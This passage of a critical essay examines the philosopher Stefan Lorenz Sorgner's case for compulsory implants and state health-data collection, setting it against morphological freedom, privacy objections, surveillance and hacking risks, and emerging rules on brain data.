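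Sorgner's case against relying on volunteers is stronger. When Delfin asked him about the political theorist Danielle Allen's proposal for apps that people could choose to join, Sorgner compared them to organ donation. Most Germans approve of it but never register as donors, while in Austria, where everyone is a donor unless they object, hardly anyone objects. This is good evidence that defaults matter, but Austrians can still say no, so the example supports an opt-out system and not a duty. The comparison also fits implants poorly, because a country can make people donors without their doing anything, but they have to turn up for an operation to get a chip.

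### Morphological freedom

Sorgner's idea of a compulsory chip conflicts with morphological freedom, the right to change one's body or leave it as it is, which he has defended at least as strongly. On the FUTURES Podcast in February 2022, he called this right enormously important and said it should be limited only where using it would harm someone else.

He interprets this right broadly. According to Blackford, he objects in *We Have Always Been Cyborgs* to calling people insane for wanting a healthy leg removed, because this denies that their wishes are really their own. Sorgner (2023) also argues that taking away a smartphone that someone uses to control a cochlear implant, a hearing device, may violate their bodily integrity. By that reasoning, implanting a chip in someone's hand against their will surely violates it too.

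Sorgner's exception for harm to others does not justify compulsory chips. On his principles, the state could make an infected man stay at home, because he would endanger his colleagues by going to work. But most people without a chip are not infected. In the interview where he called for compulsory chips, Sorgner also said that people should be punished only for acts that directly harm another person. Refusing a chip is not such an act, so by his own rule the state could not even fine those who refuse.

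By 2022 he was also less sure about compulsory vaccination. In the week that Austria introduced it for adults against Covid, he said of such policies on the FUTURES Podcast that he was "not even certain whether that's an appropriate stance". He was probably thinking of Covid rather than smallpox, and he did not mention chips. But his 2020 argument for compulsory chips treated compulsory vaccination as settled, so doubt about compulsory vaccination weakens that argument. He also declined to give a general answer on whether the law should one day make parents accept a safe genetic change that gave their child 30 more years of life, saying that it depends on the cultural situation.

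In Paić's *An interview with Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, from around the same time, Sorgner says that people ought to have the right to alter themselves if they can do so reliably and safely. In 2020 he had used reliability and safety to help justify a duty. The later position fits the rest of his philosophy much better.

### Whether he still wants the duty

By Blackford's account, Sorgner still supported implanted chips in his 2022 book, where RFID implants supply part of the data for predictive maintenance and send it to a central repository under government control. In his reply to Blackford and other critics, Sorgner used the example of vaccination again, this time to defend collecting personal data on the scale that China does. He wrote that if a smallpox vaccine works for others, we should use it too. He did not mention implants in this argument.

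In his 2026 statements, Sorgner still supports a duty to provide data. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The alternative to the US and China on AI?*, he says that sharing biometric data must become a civic duty, because a collection that people can opt out of is fragmented and distorted. In *Faster, Higher, Further, Smarter*, he again calls for comprehensive collection of personal data and gives morphological freedom a particularly important role. He doesn't mention chip implants in either text, which could mean that he has dropped the duty to have a chip or only that nobody asked him about it.

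The two duties are hard to separate. A government can collect hospital records and readings from people's watches without implanting anything. But predictive maintenance, as Sorgner described it in 2020, needs a constant supply of readings, and some of these can come only from a sensor inside the body. If the civic duty covers those readings, everyone must have the sensor, which makes implants compulsory again. If it covers only the data that people's doctors and devices already produce, people keep their morphological freedom, but the data will have gaps where people have chosen not to have a sensor.

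## The risks he names and his answers to them

The risk that worries Sorgner most is surveillance, which his own plan to close gaps in the data creates. In *Cyborgs, Freedom, and the Internet Panopticon* (Sorgner, 2019), he compares the connected world to the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. Its cells form a ring around a dark tower. Prisoners cannot see whether anyone is in the tower, so they behave as if a guard were always watching. Sorgner thinks that everyone in a technologically advanced society already lives in an "internet panopticon". Phones record where people are, emails and searches reveal their psychology, and health data reveal the state of their bodies. Implants would combine all these data. He considers this surveillance the most serious challenge of the digital age, but he would rather live with it than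 give up the internet.

### Health in exchange for data

Sorgner set out his case for surveillance in the 2020 interview with Delfin. Medical researchers need large amounts of data, because more data makes the correlations they find more reliable. Volunteers won't supply enough, as German organ donation suggests, so the state must make everyone take part. Most people think that more healthy years would improve their lives, so a society that has to choose between health and privacy should choose health. Sorgner thinks people would lose less than they fear, because they really value freedom rather than privacy, and a state can respect their freedom even if it knows everything about them. He admitted that the idea "terrifies me, too", but he thought it the best feasible option.

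In return, people would get universal health care. The government would store the personal data and pass a version without names to drug companies, under contracts that limit what the companies can charge for the resulting drugs. The savings would help pay for public health insurance.

Most Europeans already have universal health care, so they would be giving up their data in addition to what they already pay for it. The data might also bring in little money. EU countries spend about €3,700 per person on health each year. In 2023 Facebook, which is good at making money from data, took in about $75 per European user, or roughly 2% of that sum. Medical data may be worth more than the data Facebook collects, but they would have to be worth far more to fund much of Europe's hospital care.

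Voluntary data collection has also worked better than Sorgner suggests. UK Biobank, a research collection, invited 9.2 million people to join between 2006 and 2010, and about 500,000 did. The 5.5% response rate supports his pessimism, and so does the volunteers' better-than-average health. But researchers have used their data for thousands of studies, so a lot of medical research doesn't need everyone's data.

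An opt-out scheme would leave smaller gaps. In England, roughly one patient in twenty has refused to let the health service share their records for research and planning. If 5% of a population opt out, and a disease affects a share *p* of those who stay and *q* of those who leave, the data are wrong by 0.05(*q* − *p*). If 10% of those who stay have diabetes and 20% of those who leave do, the true rate is 10.5% and the data show 10%, which is close enough for most purposes. But if a stigmatised infection affects 0.1% of those who stay and 2% of those who leave, the true rate is 0.195%, nearly twice what the data show.

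Sorgner's worry about gaps is therefore strongest for conditions that people have a reason to hide. But he also wants a society so tolerant that nobody would have a reason to hide them. Few people with these conditions would then opt out, and the state would hardly need to compel anyone. If society were less tolerant, compulsion would expose the people whom disclosure could harm most.

### Why people want privacy

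Sorgner takes two explanations of the wish for privacy from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. One is the property theory, which holds that a person's data belong to her, so a government that takes them robs her. Sorgner answers that this is not robbery if she gets something she wants in exchange, such as health insurance.

A person who cannot refuse to hand over her data is not selling it. In his interview with Il Sole 24 Ore, Sorgner treats data as a public levy, which is a better description because nobody expects taxpayers to consent individually. Blackford also mentions taxes as a duty that liberal societies accept. But the government could learn a good deal about how someone spends her nights from a sensor that records her pulse, which it cannot learn from the money she pays in tax.

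The second explanation, the sanction theory, is that people want privacy because they fear punishment. Sorgner thinks this fear is reasonable only where the rules are bad. Nobody should be able to hide a murder, but people also hide drug use or polyamory, and Germany was still prosecuting gay men within living memory. He proposes getting rid of the bad rules so that people have less to fear from being watched.

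Blackford doubts that this would be enough. He cites the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who points out that people can suffer when others learn that they are illiterate, have attempted suicide or have cancer, although they have done nothing wrong. Blackford also retells a story from the novelist Milan Kundera. After the Russian invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the police secretly recorded the dissident writer Jan Procházka talking to a friend, and later broadcast the conversations. Procházka had done what people do in private, such as speaking ill of his friends and telling dirty jokes, and at first the broadcasts ruined his reputation.

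Antonio Allegra, who edited the journal issue containing Sorgner's 2019 essay, objects that privacy may be valuable in itself. People lock the bathroom door even though everybody knows what they do inside and nobody will punish them for it, which supports his objection. Sorgner could count embarrassment as a sanction too, but then changing the law would not remove the need for privacy.

In his reply to Blackford, Sorgner denied underestimating privacy and said he was extremely hesitant to share his own data while technology companies are the ones who profit from it. This shows he dislikes the present system, but it doesn't address the possibility that privacy matters even when nobody abuses the data. He also doesn't discuss Blackford's example of a woman with a strong and lasting desire not to have a chip that reports on her.

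### The three safeguards

Sorgner proposes three protections against abuse. Algorithms should do nearly all the work on the data, with human access only in special circumstances. The law should punish people only for directly harming others. And electronic governance should make decisions about the data more transparent.

Blackford finds the first protection plausible up to a point, since it makes little sense to feel ashamed in front of an algorithm. But he wonders what will happen when the police want to use the data, perhaps to find murderers at first and later to watch people with suspicious sympathies. Restricting human access would not help much, because an official could have a program search the records for everyone who visited a certain clinic and look only at the list of names.

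The limit on punishment, if it existed, would protect the people on that list. Blackford thinks surveillance will arrive long before the tolerance that is supposed to make it safe, and he mentions the US Supreme Court's June 2022 decision to end the constitutional protection of abortion. In some states, a sensor network that detected pregnancies as a health service that spring would have become a source of evidence by the autumn.

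Transparency is the most practical of the three. Estonia already lets patients see online who has opened their medical records, which gives doctors a reason not to snoop. In Il Sole 24 Ore, Sorgner goes further and promises citizens "absolute transparency". But seeing that an official has misused your data only helps if there is an independent court or regulator to complain to.

### When the government changes

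All three safeguards are rules, and a new government can repeal them while keeping the data. In his reply to critics, Sorgner says that voters may elect authoritarian politicians, that comprehensive data collection makes abuse more likely, and that he is "terribly scared" of these possibilities. He still prefers an EU institution that collects everyone's data, because he sees no other way for Europe to maintain its quality of life.

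Umbrello thinks this underestimates how hard it is to take back a technology. His example of the Colorado thermostats shows how a convenience can become a means of control in an emergency. The energy supplier locked the Nest thermostats even though Google, not the supplier, makes them. A health ministry could likewise gain control of an implant it had neither designed nor sold.

Umbrello relies on the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that nobody can know all the consequences of a technology until people use it widely, by which time they may depend on it too much to remove it. He fears that predictive maintenance could become a condition of treatment, and points to hospitals that refused care to people without a Covid vaccination. He also compares Sorgner's reasoning with that of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In a 2019 presentation, the commission treated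 American "legacy systems", including credit cards and private cars, as obstacles to keeping up with China. Umbrello thinks that Sorgner likewise wants Europe to collect data because China does, with the word "democratically" added.

Sorgner answers that Europe should copy what works, as it would with a smallpox vaccine. This is partly fair, since an idea isn't bad just because the Chinese government had it first. But a later government could easily use a database against the people in it, which it couldn't do with a smallpox vaccination.

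One of Umbrello's examples partly supports Sorgner. The low bridges on Long Island kept poorer New Yorkers away from the beaches only until they could afford cars, so social change can defeat the purpose of a design. Sorgner also argues that cultures can change quickly. When Fuller called the administration of Sorgner's data scheme "incredibly utopian", Sorgner replied that China already had a comparable system and that Germany had quickly turned from a totalitarian state into a liberal democracy. However, Germany had changed from a democracy into a totalitarian state even faster, in 1933.

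Before the Second World War, Dutch population registers recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative purposes. After invading in 1940, the Germans used the registers to find Jews, about three quarters of whom did not survive the war. In 1943 members of the Dutch resistance attacked the Amsterdam registry to destroy its cards, which would be much harder to do with a database backed up in several countries.

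Technical protections are the most likely to survive a bad government. In Danielle Allen's contact-tracing scheme, data would stay on people's phones for a while and then disappear. A blood-sugar sensor could work the same way, since it can compare today's reading with last month's and warn its owner without sending data to the state. Researchers do need to combine many people's data, but not every study requires a permanent file on each citizen.

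### America, China and Europe

Sorgner bases his fear that Europe will fall behind on a comparison of three ways of handling data. In the United States, companies collect the data. He objects that this makes the companies quasi-political powers, that each company holds only the kind of data its business produces, and that users get too little in return. In China, the state collects the data efficiently, but according to values he thinks Europeans cannot accept. Europe protects its citizens' data, but he thinks it wastes them.

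In a passage from *We Have Always Been Cyborgs* that Umbrello quotes, Sorgner predicts that Europe will have to buy data from China, and that the Chinese will then keep visiting Europe mainly for the history and the food. This is less convincing given that the United States leads the world in developing new drugs without any compulsory national collection of health data. He thinks average Americans do worse than Europeans. In his view, the richest Americans with rare diseases get unrivalled treatment, but universal health care gives Europeans better survival rates. That is a good argument for universal health care, but Europe achieved it without total surveillance.

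Sorgner discussed the three systems again in *Cyborg Ethics* (February 2025), an episode of a podcast series on BCIs. He criticised the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and proposed that governments manage a collection of anonymised medical data to support health care and make Europe more competitive. This sounds milder than his 2020 proposal, in which the government held personal data and only the companies received an anonymous version. It may be the same plan, though, since he told *Il Sole 24 Ore* that a democratic system would make data collection compulsory.

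If he did mean fully anonymous data, the GDPR would hardly be an obstacle, because it doesn't apply to such data. But the state couldn't use anonymous data for predictive maintenance, since it would know that somebody was about to fall ill but not whom to warn.

The EU has adopted a more modest version of his idea. Its regulation on a European Health Data Space, in force since March 2025, will allow researchers to apply to study health records in secure computing environments, mostly from 2029. Patients will be able to opt out, and nobody may use the data to set insurance premiums or decide whom to hire.

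### Seven hundred bugs

Delfin asked Sorgner why he favoured implants despite the danger of hacking. He answered that the advantages "clearly outweigh the challenges" and that people have to deal with security anyway. Delfin later quoted Karen Sandler, the head of the Software Freedom Conservancy, who estimates that software has one bug per 100 lines and that a pacemaker has 70,000 lines, which implies 700 bugs. Delfin then asked whether Sorgner favoured monitoring his own biometrics. Sorgner replied that such monitoring should become a legal obligation and moved on to privacy, without mentioning the bugs.

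Most of the 700 would do no harm, and an attacker could probably exploit only a few, but one may be enough. In 2017 the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, because someone nearby could have used radio equipment to drain the battery or change the pacing. The agency knew of no attacks, but patients had to visit a clinic to get the update.

Sorgner is right about pacemakers, since many patients would be much worse off without one. A healthy person gains far less from a sensor, so the same security flaw is a better reason to refuse it. A legal duty to have the sensor would take away that choice and might expose millions of people to the same flaw at once. The danger also depends on what the implant does. An attacker who takes over a glucose sensor can steal or falsify readings, but one who takes over a BCI like Warwick's could change what its owner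 feels.

### Companies and the price of a longer life

In August 2025 Sorgner wrote about corporate power and inequality in the Italian magazine L'Espresso. According to John Cabot University's *Overcoming the Biological Limits of Humanity* (2025), he sees 2024 as the turning point in transhumanism's involvement with politics, because Musk founded America PAC that year to support Donald Trump. He also describes hubs in Montenegro, Honduras and Thailand where people test ways to slow ageing. He asks whether longer lives will be a privilege of the wealthy or a universal right, and who owns the data that neurochips produce.

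Sorgner's earlier arguments suggest an answer based on ownership, in which the person with the chip owns the data and gives them to the state as payment, and the state lets companies use an anonymous version on terms it sets. But the maker of a BCI may need the signals to keep the device working, so it could have them long before the state does. Owning the data would also give a patient little power over the company. When the American firm Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, more than 350 blind people were left with ageing electronics in their eyes, and owning their data would not have got the implants repaired.

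Sorgner's answer to inequality is universal health insurance and the government's power to bargain for lower drug prices. This could work well for a pill that costs little to make once invented, but it would work less well for a brain implant, because each patient needs a surgeon and an operating theatre, and more data will not make those cheap. Sorgner himself told Delfin that there is never too much money for health. If insurers have to ration BCIs, they will presumably cover people who cannot speak or move first, and leave healthy people who want a better memory to pay themselves.

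### Data from the brain

Sorgner told Delfin that "we have to give up all of our digital data", and he made no exception for data from the brain. In the 2019 essay he had predicted that people would write by thinking, with a BCI turning their thoughts into text. If people wrote this way and gave up all their data, the state would have access to sentences they had decided not to send.

Reading private thoughts through an implant is no longer far-fetched. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford reported that they could decode sentences that people with severe paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy, using electrodes in the motor cortex. When participants silently counted shapes on a screen, the decoder also detected some of the numbers, although nobody had asked them to say anything to it. Sorgner would punish people only for acts that harm others, so on his principles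 nobody could go to prison for an imagined sentence, though an employer or a jealous husband might still react badly to one.

Lawmakers disagree about whether brain data need rules of their own. The GDPR does not mention brain data by name, but it covers them when they concern an identifiable person. EuroDIG's *Neurotechnology and privacy* (2025), a session at a European forum on internet governance, considered whether the law needs a new category of "mental data". Kiesow Cortez's *Neurotechnology and Privacy* (2025) compares the European and American approaches. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data that a former senator had recorded with one of its headsets. Colorado added neural data to its privacy law in 2024.

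A category limited to brain signals would miss some of the danger. Delfin quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who points out that temperature, blood pressure and heart rate, recorded while someone watches a video, can reveal what makes them laugh or cry. The same readings are harmless when a cardiologist uses them to check a heart. Restricting what people may infer from the data would therefore make more sense than listing the organs that need protection.

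In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology, which is not legally binding. In it they called for explicit consent and warned employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity. Sorgner's compulsory data collection would conflict with the demand for consent unless he exempted brain data. Kunz and colleagues tested a safeguard that leaves the decision to the user. Their decoder ignored inner speech until the user imagined a password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time. The password would protect only the decoded words, though, because anyone who obtained the raw recordings could run a different decoder on them.
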